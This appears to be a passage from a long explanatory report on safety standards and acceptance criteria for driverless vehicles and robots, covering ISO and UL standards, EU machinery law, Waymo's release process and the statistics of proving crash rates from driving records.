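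The usual reply is that the results apply only to the test conditions, and that developers will tune their vehicles to pass. This is a good reason not to rely on the score alone, but the city still has to choose. One remedy would be to require the same measurements in every safety case. The UL 4600 clause on perception is a step towards this, but companies might still define a missed detection differently. One might count a child as missed only if the detector never reports the child, and another if the report comes too late for the vehicle to stop. Shared definitions would make the rates more comparable without restricting anyone's design.

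Prescriptive rules are also easier to check. An inspector can tell in minutes whether a vehicle has a second braking channel, and a company without one has clearly broken the rule. With a safety case, the company and the authority can argue for months about whether the evidence is sufficient. UL 4600 helps by requiring an orderly case, but its assessments emphasise whether a case is "reasonably complete and well formed", and a well-formed case can still rest on weak tests. However, a quick check may miss the real danger, as the shuttle's braking test did.

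Cost is a more serious problem for small organisations. A firm that makes one slow campus shuttle might prefer a 20-page checklist to the 291 pages of UL 4600, and so might an authority with two engineers. Koopman answers that "you only have to do the stuff that matters", but someone still has to decide what matters and justify the omissions. A large company can spread that expense over thousands of vehicles. However, a checklist would be cheap only for a firm whose design resembles the one the checklist was written for. A firm with a new design would have to wait for an amendment or seek an exemption.

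Some people object that it is too early for any standard because it would lock in outdated technology. The unofficial guide to UL 4600 replies that the standard requires no particular technology and that UL expects to update it every year or two. The first point is convincing, but updates have been slower than expected. The March 2023 edition is still current more than three and a half years later, and end-to-end driving models have spread in the meantime. Goal-based standards therefore also become outdated, although this does less harm because developers must add any topics the lists omit.

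A prescriptive rule is easy to write when it has few exceptions, as with the UN requirement to fit a data recorder. Koopman and Widen propose fixed limits on behaviour, such as a requirement to clear the lane for a fire truck. These would give police and regulators a clear breach that a company could not excuse by citing its low average risk. But they are harder to write because they have more exceptions. On a narrow street, for example, the only space outside the lane may be a pavement full of people. A taxi company would still have to specify what its taxi does there and argue that this is acceptably safe.

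## Safety standards for robots and mobile machines

Prescriptive rules have worked well for factory robots because these machines have a simple safe response. A welding arm stops when a worker comes too close, and once stopped it can do little harm. Engineers can therefore often make a robot safe without proving that it does its job well. This is harder for robots that work among the public or need power to stay upright.

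### Fences, limits and stops

The oldest way to protect workers from a robot is to fence it in. A robot arm that lifts car doors, for example, works inside a cage, and opening the gate trips a switch that stops the arm. If a worker could reach the arm before it stops, the gate stays locked until the arm is still. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to first remove hazards through the design where possible, then add guards and other protective devices, and finally warn users about the remaining risks.

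Many robots now work beside people without a fence. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its current Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers three ways of sharing a workspace:

- Under hand-guided control, a worker leads the arm by hand.
- Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track how far away people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it.
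- Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure.

For contact between robots and people, engineers have used the limits in a 2016 specification, ISO/TS 15066. It limits a sustained squeeze to 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and to 65 newtons on the face. According to OEM Magazine, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated this specification. The revision, the first major one since 2011, also made the functional-safety requirements explicit and added cybersecurity requirements.

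A robot that meets these limits can still be dangerous in use, for example when its gripper holds a knife. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), a summary of Part 1's scope, therefore describes the robot as an "incomplete machine". The company that installs it has to assess the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings under Part 2.

ISO 10218 distinguishes between an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, and a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers automatically, for example when someone steps through a light beam. After a protective stop, the robot can resume work once the area is clear. Robot safety relies mainly on the protective stop because it works even if nobody notices the danger.

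### Performance levels

The reliability of a protective stop depends on its sensors, wiring and brakes. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, gives each safety function a performance level from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of rates of dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to protect people.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
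|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | 10,000 hours (about 1 year of continuous running) |
| b | 3 to 10 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| c | 1 to 3 | 330,000 hours (38 years) |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 million hours (1,140 years) |

To choose the level, engineers consider how serious an injury could be, how often people are near the hazard, and whether they could get out of the way. The ASIL ratings for cars use similar factors, but the last one there is about a driver instead of the worker beside the machine. If a robot could seriously injure people who are often near it, it needs level d when they could probably avoid the harm and level e when they could not. A low failure rate alone is not enough to meet the level. Designers usually reach level d with two channels that check each other, so that no single fault disables the stop.

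The upper limit for level d matches that of SIL 2 in IEC 61508 and is 100 times looser than the ASIL D hardware target. A fleet of 200 warehouse robots, each running 6,000 hours a year, accumulates 1.2 million hours annually. At the limit, about one robot a year would lose its protective stop. The loss injures someone only if a person is in the robot's way before anyone discovers the fault.

These rates cover faults, not functional insufficiencies. Robot makers avoid many insufficiencies by giving the safety function a very simple job.

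### A warehouse robot with a certified scanner

ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), applies to driverless trucks in workplaces, including those sold as "autonomous mobile robots". For example, a hypothetical truck carries shelves at 1.5 metres per second, and a neural network chooses its route and speed. A separate laser scanner, certified to level d, monitors the strip of floor up to 2 metres ahead. If anything enters the strip, a safety controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes, regardless of the network's commands.

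The robot covers 0.45 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, then another 0.75 metres as it slows to a stop at 1.5 metres per second squared. The total is 1.2 metres, which leaves 0.8 metres to spare.

According to the American standards body ANSI, ISO 3691-4 calls for brakes that can stop the truck within the range at which it detects people, and that engage automatically if the power fails or the truck loses control of its speed or steering. The stopping distance holds only under stated conditions, such as a given speed and friction. If spilled oil reduces the braking to 0.6 metres per second squared, the truck needs 2.3 metres to stop and hits a person standing 2 metres away. Keeping the floor clean is therefore part of the safety argument.

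If the network mistakes a ladder for a shadow or steers the robot toward a worker, the robot will still stop, because the scanner reacts to anything solid in the strip. Engineers can specify and test this function thoroughly. The company can also retrain the network every week without repeating the scanner and brake tests.

All this depends on keeping the network out of the safety function, which is easy to get wrong. A faster robot needs a longer strip, so many robots switch between strips of different lengths. If the network selects the strip, it could select the short one while the robot is moving fast, so the company would have to rely on the network for safety. The safety controller should instead select the strip using its own wheel sensors. Even then, a scanner mounted near the floor detects ankles within the strip, but a plank sticking out sideways from the load can hit the shoulder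 of someone standing outside it.

### The same robot in a hospital corridor

A hospital now buys the robot to carry linen. Nurses are rushing a patient to surgery on a bed 1 metre wide when they meet the robot, which is 0.7 metres wide and has stopped in the middle of a 2.2-metre corridor. The bed cannot get past because there are only 0.75 metres on either side. The scanner detects the nurses and keeps the robot where it is for as long as they stand in front of it, so the robot blocks the patient even though every part of the safety function has worked correctly.

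Pushing the robot aside may not work either, because brakes that engage when the power fails would hold it in place. The developer could add a release handle, keep the robot close to one wall to leave 1.5 metres for the bed, or restrict it to service corridors. The developer can write each remedy as a fixed rule that an inspector can check in minutes.

Suppose the hospital also wants the robot to clear the corridor within 20 seconds of an alarm. The robot then has to find an empty alcove and drive there with people around it, when the scanner would normally keep it still. Whether it succeeds depends on the network, the map and the hospital's wireless link, and the scanner's certificate provides no evidence about any of them.

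At this point the company needs a goal-based case. It can keep the certificate as evidence for its claim about collisions and add a claim about obstruction with its own acceptance criterion and evidence, such as timed drills on a busy ward. A robot that moves more readily when people are near clears the corridor faster but is more likely to bump into someone. Separate certificates for the scanner and the navigation would not establish how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce the other. The SACE method is useful here because it also covers conditions outside the planned ones, such as an evacuation.

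None of the robot standards fits the hospital robot exactly. ISO 3691-4 is for industrial trucks, and ISO 10218-1 excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can reach. The closest is probably ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, extends it to robots in homes and businesses and sets requirements for physical contact with people. The revision excludes medical applications, but carrying linen is probably not one. In June 2026 the revision was still an unpublished final draft.

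UL 4600 is not limited to road vehicles and could guide the overall safety case, since a robot that drives itself around a hospital raises many of the same questions as a driverless taxi. Its examples come largely from roads, however, so the company would have to compile its own list of hospital hazards, such as trailing drip lines and patients who walk unsteadily. UL 4600 is much less suitable for a robot arm bolted to the floor, which is not a vehicle.

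In the warehouse, a full safety case would add considerable cost and probably little protection. The staff are trained, a stopped robot is mostly an inconvenience, and conformance to ISO 3691-4 covers most of what an assessor would ask about. The company needs a broader argument only for the hazards that stopping does not remove.

### Robots that need power to stay upright

Stopping a legged robot can cause an injury. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by the robot-component maker Novanta, explains that humanoid and four-legged robots rely on continuous active control, so many of them fall over if their motors lose power.

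Suppose a humanoid 1.7 metres tall uses the warehouse robot's safety function. When the scanner detects an approaching worker, the controller stops the humanoid 0.8 metres away and cuts its power. The humanoid could then fall and injure the worker, who would have been unharmed without the protective stop. If it topples stiffly, like a plank, its head reaches the floor at about 25 km/h.

The designer has several alternatives, each with a cost:

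- The robot can stand still with its motors on. The Machinery Regulation permits such a stop if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped state. But the balance software then becomes a safety function that has to keep working after a fault, much like a driverless taxi's steering.
- The robot can kneel before it cuts the power. This takes time and requires working joints, which it may not have if a faulty joint caused the stop.
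- People can stay further away from the robot than it is tall. This is simple and easy to check, but it rules out much of the close work for which companies want humanoids.

The regulation requires that emergency stops work "without creating additional risks", that a loss of power not lead to a hazardous situation, and that machines be stable enough not to overturn. A humanoid that collapses when someone presses its emergency stop would struggle to meet any of these requirements. The regulation exempts a machine from having an emergency stop if the device would not reduce the risk, but the other two requirements still apply.

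Existing standards offer little guidance for self-balancing industrial robots. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 3691-4 excludes robots with actively controlled stability, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. That proposal became ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, whose stated scope is self-balancing robots in industrial environments, with any number of legs, wheels or arms. A committee was still reviewing the draft in June 2026, and ISO normally puts a draft to a vote of its national members before publishing it. ISO is also drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots that ISO 3691-4 leaves out, but it excludes self-balancing ones.

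Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a manufacturer can still use the older standards for individual parts, such as the scanner or the arm, but it has to make its own argument that the robot falls rarely enough and far enough from people.

### Why a success rate is not a safety claim

Companies are already trying humanoids on production lines. On 10 November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik, a humanoid sorted car parts with 96 per cent success. The robot worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). It picked metal brackets out of loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them.

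This result is impressive for a task that requires both judgement and dexterity. Google DeepMind presented it as a measure of performance, and it does not measure safety. A harmless error, such as dropping a bracket into the wrong container, counts as a failure, but a robot could place every bracket correctly and get a perfect score while swinging its elbow through a nearby worker's space.

Suppose the robot attempts one bracket every 30 seconds. At a 96 per cent success rate, it fails about five times an hour. If one failure in 1,000 injures someone, there is an injury about every 200 hours; if only one in 10 million does, there is one about every 2 million hours. The 96 per cent success rate is equally compatible with either injury rate. Raising it to 99 per cent would not necessarily make anyone safer, since the remaining failures might be the dangerous ones.

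A safety claim for this robot would have to be about harm. For example, the company might claim that the arm strikes a person hard enough to cause injury less than once in a million hours. It could support this with force limits, a protective stop and evidence about falls. The claim might hold even if the robot dropped half its brackets. The success rate is also hard to interpret because, as 凤凰网 notes, Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true rate could be as low as 80 per cent.

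Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Jailbreak safety test on the same day. The test gives a model hundreds of harmful instructions disguised as ordinary requests and measures how often it resists them. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier robotics model. This is useful evidence for a claim about malicious instructions. But Argon is not the model that controlled the arms in the factory, and resisting harmful instructions does not prevent physical accidents, such as a robot falling on someone.

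### Self-evolving safety functions in EU law

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes road vehicles that fall under the EU's type-approval law, so it covers warehouse robots but not driverless taxis. According to the European Parliament, the regulation requires an outside body to assess six categories of product. Two of them concern "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", either in a separate safety component or built into a machine. When the learning system is built into a machine, the outside body assesses only that system.

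The regulation also requires that the controls of self-evolving machines that work with some autonomy keep the machine within its defined task and space. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep this data for a year. It must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The machine's own learning must not change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, so the hospital robot may learn a quicker route to the laundry but may not learn to shorten its scanner strip. The manufacturer must also assess in advance the hazards that could foreseeably arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in the intended way.

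These requirements are mostly goal-based, so it is up to the manufacturer to show how a neural network stays within its permitted space. The easiest way is probably to have a simpler, certified device enforce the boundary.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Its references to a "learning phase" and an "intended evolution" support a narrow reading, in which the term covers only machines that keep learning after their sale. A broader reading would include any safety function produced by machine learning, even if the network never changes afterwards. Most of the problems with a learned detector, such as gaps in its training data, are just as serious when the network is frozen, so a cautious manufacturer would ask an outside body to assess a frozen network too.

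The question mostly doesn't arise for the warehouse design, because its network performs no safety function. In the hospital, the same network has to clear the corridor after an alarm. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and could increase the risk if it fails. Clearing the corridor arguably fits that definition, so if the network also counts as self-evolving, moving it from the warehouse to the hospital would make an outside assessment compulsory.

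## How safe is safe enough

Where neither a standard nor the law limits a vehicle's total risk, the company has to propose a limit and defend it. Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry had no consensus on how to show that a company's vehicles are ready for the road. Four acceptance criteria come up most often, and they differ mainly in what the company compares its vehicle with.

| Criterion | Point of comparison | Main users | Evidence that would meet it |
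|---|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | The cost of reducing the risk further | British regulators | A list of possible safety measures, with a reason for leaving out each one not adopted |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | What society accepts in the circumstances | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, US and EU regulators | A hazard analysis, with no serious danger left untreated without good reason |
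| Positive risk balance | Harm from human driving in similar conditions | The German car industry; driverless-taxi companies in public statements | Crash rates below a matched human baseline, first predicted and later measured |
| Competent and careful driver | What a good driver would do | The UN rules of 2026 | Tests against a model of such a driver, or against a description of how one behaves |

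### Reasonable and unreasonable risk

Under ALARP, a company has to keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. Suppose fitting a £400 sensor to each of 1,000 taxis would prevent about one death over the fleet's ten-year life. The company would be spending £400,000 to save a life, so it should fit the sensor. If the sensor cost £200,000, the company would be spending £200 million to save a life and could reasonably refuse. A taxi much safer than any human driver could still fail the ALARP test if the company had left out the £400 sensor.

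*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) notes that tolerability criteria often include a level at which a company may accept a hazard only if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Above that level, the company has to reduce the risk, whatever the cost, or give up the activity.

ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Nobody can compare a crash rate directly with that definition. US regulators consider how useful the product is, how severe and likely the harm is, and whether a safer design is feasible, as Koopman and Widen explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). In practice, regulators look at one feature at a time, usually through a recall after complaints or injuries. Koopman and Widen therefore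 see less difference between this criterion and ALARP than one would expect from the names. Under both, the question is whether the company could and should have reduced a particular risk further.

Assessing a vehicle one feature at a time can miss that it is mediocre at everything. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There would be more crashes than today, but engineers might find no specific defect, which would leave the regulator no grounds for a recall.

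European rules deal with this by adding a comparison with human driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that EU law ties this baseline to the system's ODD, while the older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses the same baseline without tying it to the ODD. Under the UN regulation, it is therefore unclear whether a system for motorway traffic jams has to match human drivers in traffic jams or on roads in general.

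### Fewer harms than human driving

Positive risk balance became prominent in 2017 through a German government ethics commission, which held that licensing an automated system is justifiable only if the system promises less harm than human driving. Companies usually compare deaths per mile, but *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends including injuries and mentions stricter versions, such as comparing only with unimpaired drivers.

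The human baseline is easy to get wrong because risk varies with driving conditions. Koopman and Widen report that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road. Suppose a driverless taxi fleet causes one death per 100 million miles, which is better than the US average of about one per 74 million. If human drivers on the same quiet streets in the same fair weather cause only one per 200 million, the fleet's death rate is twice theirs.

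Good safety equipment can also hide poor automated driving. In one of Koopman and Widen's examples, an automated fleet has 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic only because all its vehicles have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The same vehicles would be even safer with human drivers. They call this a "risk subsidy". They also cite data on early users of one supervised driving feature, whose estimated crash rate was 11 per cent higher with the feature on than off.

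There is no agreed margin either. Koopman and Widen cite Liu and others, who found that people might tolerate vehicles four to five times as safe as human drivers, but that broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement.

### The competent and careful driver

The UN rules compare the system with a competent and careful driver and also require it to be free from unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Such a driver is a higher bar than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading their phones. But crash statistics don't record who was competent and careful, so somebody has to decide how such a driver would behave.

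The UN's draft guidance leaves that decision to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment under which manufacturers explain how they define and apply the concept, taking account of national differences. They may use a reference driver, a behaviour-based approach or a combination, and the guidance does not treat any one approach as better. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working party responsible for the guidance expected the World Forum to discuss it in November 2026 and vote in March.

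A manufacturer using a reference driver compares its system with a particular standard of driver, such as a computer model with a set reaction time or a selected group of drivers in crash data. In a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer describes what a careful driver does, such as slowing down beside parked vans, and tests whether the system does the same.

Whether an autonomous vehicle counts as safe enough can depend on which driver it is compared with. Suppose an autonomous taxi passes parked vans at 30 km/h on a wet road, and a child steps out 11 metres ahead. The taxi starts braking after half a second, slows at 4 metres per second squared and needs 13 metres to stop, so it hits the child. A model driver who starts at the same speed and brakes at the same rate, but takes a full second to react, needs 17 metres and hits the child harder, so the taxi does better than the model. But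 a careful driver would have passed the vans at 20 km/h and, even with the one-second reaction, would have stopped in less than 10 metres, before reaching the child.

Koopman makes a similar criticism of NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model driver that Waymo uses. The model responds only once a conflict is visible. He wants companies to also consider whether the vehicle had already slowed down because of its surroundings. Under the UN guidance, an assessor could not reject a safety case merely for using a reference driver, but could ask the company to justify its model driver's starting speed.

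### How Waymo decides on a release

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) divide the hazards into architectural (such as a blind spot between sensors), behavioural (such as driving too close to others) and operational (such as badly secured cargo). They recommend judging both overall rates and single events, since a low crash rate can hide a very bad decision in one situation.

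In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Waymo's researchers later described each of the twelve criteria that the company reviews before each release (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025). The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Main basis for judgement | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a human benchmark | Collision avoidance testing; predicted collision risk |
| Performance against Waymo's own targets, or coverage of dangerous scenarios | Impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity assessment |
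| Completed analysis and follow-up | System safety; cybersecurity; verification and validation; conservative severity estimates; risk management; field safety |

Waymo tests collision avoidance in conflicts that other road users start, and sets a minimum score for each group of scenarios. For predicted collision risk, it combines real and simulated crashes and near-crashes, then compares the rate at each severity level with a human benchmark. The criterion for impeded progress limits improper stops and strandings, most of which would not appear in a crash rate. Waymo also considers how often it is still discovering new high-severity scenarios.

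The owner of each method reports its results to a steering committee of senior leaders. The committee drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The company sets or reconfirms its targets before each round of evaluation, so it can't easily lower them after a poor result.

The board can also approve a release with limits. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or allow fewer miles in a city with less familiar conditions. Suppose a company expects between one and four serious crashes per 10 million miles. If it caps the fleet at 1 million miles, it can expect at most 0.4 serious crashes while it collects more data. The cap limits the total harm but doesn't reduce a passenger's risk per mile.

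The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders can see what Waymo measures but not which result would stop a release. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to discuss more precisely what to measure and then agree on minimum benchmarks. They also say that nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number, so the final step requires judgement.

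How strictly the company applies its own targets is unclear. The 2023 paper says that missing a target will delay approval. The 2025 paper says that a single failing indicator seldom establishes unreasonable risk and that no criterion has formal priority, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The papers therefore don't settle whether a low crash rate can make up for a weak result on road rules.

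### Three fleets that test the criteria

Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Pedestrians now account for about 19 of every 100 deaths on US roads. With this fleet, those 100 deaths would fall to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 19 to 38. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 81 to 12.

The fleet has a positive risk balance if the company counts only total deaths. A European Commission ethics report from 2020 recommends that no category of road user should face more harm even when the total falls, which would rule the fleet out. Under the other criteria, the result depends largely on the cause of the extra harm. If the taxis pass too close to the kerb, they are not driving carefully, and the company can probably fix the problem cheaply. If nobody can find a cause, there is no specific defect to recall and no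 obvious safety measure whose cost can be assessed, so the fleet may satisfy both ALARP and absence of unreasonable risk despite the problem. Banning the fleet would give up the 50 lives it saves in every 100, so the company should first look for a remedy that keeps most of the gain, such as lower speeds near pedestrians.

Suppose that human drivers on average have 10 serious crashes per 10 million miles, sober and attentive ones have 6, and a driverless fleet has 8. The fleet is safer than the average driver but less safe than a competent and careful one. Whether it makes the streets safer depends on whom it replaces. It prevents crashes if it carries people who would otherwise have driven drunk, but it increases crashes by a third if it replaces sober, attentive taxi drivers. A company that compares its fleet with the average driver should therefore say which trips its vehicles will take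 over.

The last fleet has half the crash rate of human drivers but rolls through stop signs when its software classifies the junction as clear. The company knows about this but has not changed it, and a positive risk balance does not require it to. The fleet fails the test of absence of unreasonable risk because the behaviour is specific, dangerous and easy to correct, and it would probably fail ALARP for the same reason. In 2022 Tesla had to recall cars whose software did this at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen point out that the law does not excuse a negligent death because of a good record, even a record of saving 1,000 lives.

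What the company should do until the correction is ready is less clear. If it parks the taxis for three months, its passengers go back to cars that crash twice as often. Where the street layout allows, the company could route the taxis around stop signs instead.

### Average risk and the cost of delay

Koopman and Widen conclude that lower average risk is necessary but not enough. They would also require vehicles to shift no risk onto vulnerable groups, almost never drive negligently, and conform to industry safety standards. Every crash should count, including crashes that are legally someone else's fault. For example, an autonomous taxi that brakes for no visible reason may be in twice as many rear-end collisions as a human driver, even though the law blames the driver behind each time.

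They also doubt that a company can know its average risk at launch. Deaths are too rare to give a reliable estimate, and past averages would not predict the effect of a bad software update, which can affect every vehicle at once.

Koopman describes the alternative as "satisficing", a term from the social scientist Herbert Simon. The company and the people its vehicles affect set a threshold for each kind of safety, and the vehicle has to meet them all. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for missing another, which makes this approach stricter than the combined judgement Waymo describes. Once the vehicle meets every threshold, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

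The main objection is that delaying deployment also leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute this argument to a 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea of deploying automated vehicles once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so such vehicles would save about 4,000 lives a year if they did all the driving.

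A first fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers would save few lives. Suppose 1,000 taxis each drive 50,000 miles a year. At the average US rate, human drivers would cause about two deaths every three years over that distance, so a fleet with a 10 per cent lower death rate would save one life in about 15 years. Delaying that fleet for a year to fix a known danger to pedestrians would directly add very little to the expected number of deaths.

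The objection is much stronger if delaying the start by a year also delays the later expansion by a year, because the loss could then reach thousands of lives. Koopman and Widen, however, fear that a pattern of avoidable harm would make the public lose trust in the industry. That could delay the expansion for longer than the repair would have taken. The two sides therefore disagree partly about how the public would react, which neither can settle with crash rates.

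The burden of extra criteria also depends on how long they take to check. A company can show before launch that its taxis stop at stop signs, but not that they kill no more pedestrians than human drivers do. Americans drive roughly 390 million miles for each pedestrian death, and the fleet of 1,000 taxis would need almost eight years to cover that distance once. At first, a claim that the fleet shifts no risk onto pedestrians has to rest on data about injuries, near-misses and simulated crashes.

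## What driving records can show

To claim that a driverless fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers, a company has to compare two rates. The fleet's rate is the number of injury crashes it had divided by the miles it drove. The benchmark is how often people driving on similar roads have crashes of the same kind. Since crashes happen partly by chance, the company also has to show that luck would not explain a low count.

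Suppose a fleet has 20 injury crashes in 50 million miles, and human drivers would have had 50 over the same distance. The ratio is 0.40, so the fleet's rate is 60 per cent lower. Statisticians usually treat crashes as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. On that assumption, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average is 12.2 to 30.9 crashes per 50 million miles. Dividing by the 50 crashes expected of human drivers gives an interval for the ratio of 0.24 to 0.62. The record is therefore consistent with a reduction of 38 to 76 per cent, but not with a crash rate equal to that of human drivers.

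The interval accounts only for chance. If the benchmark is wrong and human drivers would have had 30 crashes, the ratio rises to 0.67 and the interval runs from 0.41 to 1.03, which includes a ratio of 1, meaning no difference. Driving more miles would narrow the interval but would not correct the benchmark, so most disputes about published crash rates concern the benchmark.

### Miles without an event

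A fleet that has never had a fatal crash still has some risk of one. Suppose the true rate is r events per mile. The probability of driving n miles without an event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. To find the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three": after n miles with no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. It is ISO 21448's formula for test distance with α set to 5 per cent. By the same rule, 600 successful night runs with a dummy could not rule out a failure rate of about one in 200.

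NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates the US death rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 294 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. The distance is much shorter for more common outcomes. The first three rates in the table are Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the cities it serves, while the death rate covers all US roads.

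| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0102 | 294 million |

A company can therefore test a claim about injuries early, but if the test allows no injury crashes, even a fleet much safer than human drivers could fail it. Waymo's fleet has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, far fewer than human drivers have. A new fleet with the same rate would still have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one injury crash in its first 0.8 million miles, and so of failing the test. The company would then have to drive the fleet further and compare crash rates, as in the example of 20 crashes against 50.

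Kalra and Paddock made this calculation famous in their RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the 2013 death rate, they calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be needed, and about 5 billion miles to show that a vehicle was 20 per cent better than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to drive the first distance, as Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, but 10,000 cars would need only six weeks. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had at that time logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

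By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about 200 times the 2016 record. That is ample for judging injuries, but the 2016 conclusion still holds for deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total at the end of 2025 as 170.7 million miles, so the fleet is adding roughly 200 million miles a year. At that pace it would take more than 20 years to reach 5 billion.

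### Adding what engineers already know

Unlike the rule of three, a Bayesian analysis includes what the company learned before the vehicle reached the road. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible death rate, and updates it with the driving record. But a record with no deaths contains too little information to correct a bad prior, so choosing a prior for mathematical convenience may in effect determine the result.

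*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) offers a remedy, conservative Bayesian inference, which co-author Lorenzo Strigini helped to develop. The assessor states only what the evidence can justify, for example 90 per cent confidence that the vehicle's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

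When there have been no deaths, the worst case has two possibilities. Either the vehicle barely meets its goal of a hundredth of the human rate (90 per cent probability), or it is very slightly worse than a human driver (10 per cent). The odds in the vehicle's favour therefore start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to improve them by a factor of 2.1. Over 69 million miles, a vehicle that barely meets the goal has a 99 per cent chance of causing no deaths, while one slightly worse than a human driver has a 47 per cent chance. That ratio is 2.1, so 69 million death-free miles are enough, compared with 275 million by RAND's method. If the assessor starts with only 10 per cent confidence, the odds have to improve by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million death-free miles.

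The engineering evidence thus replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and an assessor has to ask whether it is strong enough to do that. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simple backup systems, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. That seems optimistic when the goal is a hundredfold improvement. A backup system that stops the vehicle does little to protect a child who steps out 6 metres ahead, and an end-to-end model has few separate parts that engineers can verify.

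The method also becomes much stricter once people have died. Showing a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers after 43 deaths takes about 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method. The assessor can never claim more than the original goal, however many miles the vehicle drives, because the initial statement gave no reason to believe in anything better.

Bev Littlewood and Strigini described the underlying limit in 1993. Some systems need what they called "ultra-high" reliability, which would take an infeasible amount of testing to demonstrate through failure-free operation alone. The limit still allows the claim that a robotaxi is safer than an average driver, but mileage alone cannot support much stronger claims. To show a death rate a hundred times lower than the US average, a fleet would have to drive 29 billion miles without a death, which would take nearly 150 years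 at Waymo's 2026 pace. Bayesian methods reduce the mileage needed only when there is already strong evidence from another source.

### What the crash and insurance studies found

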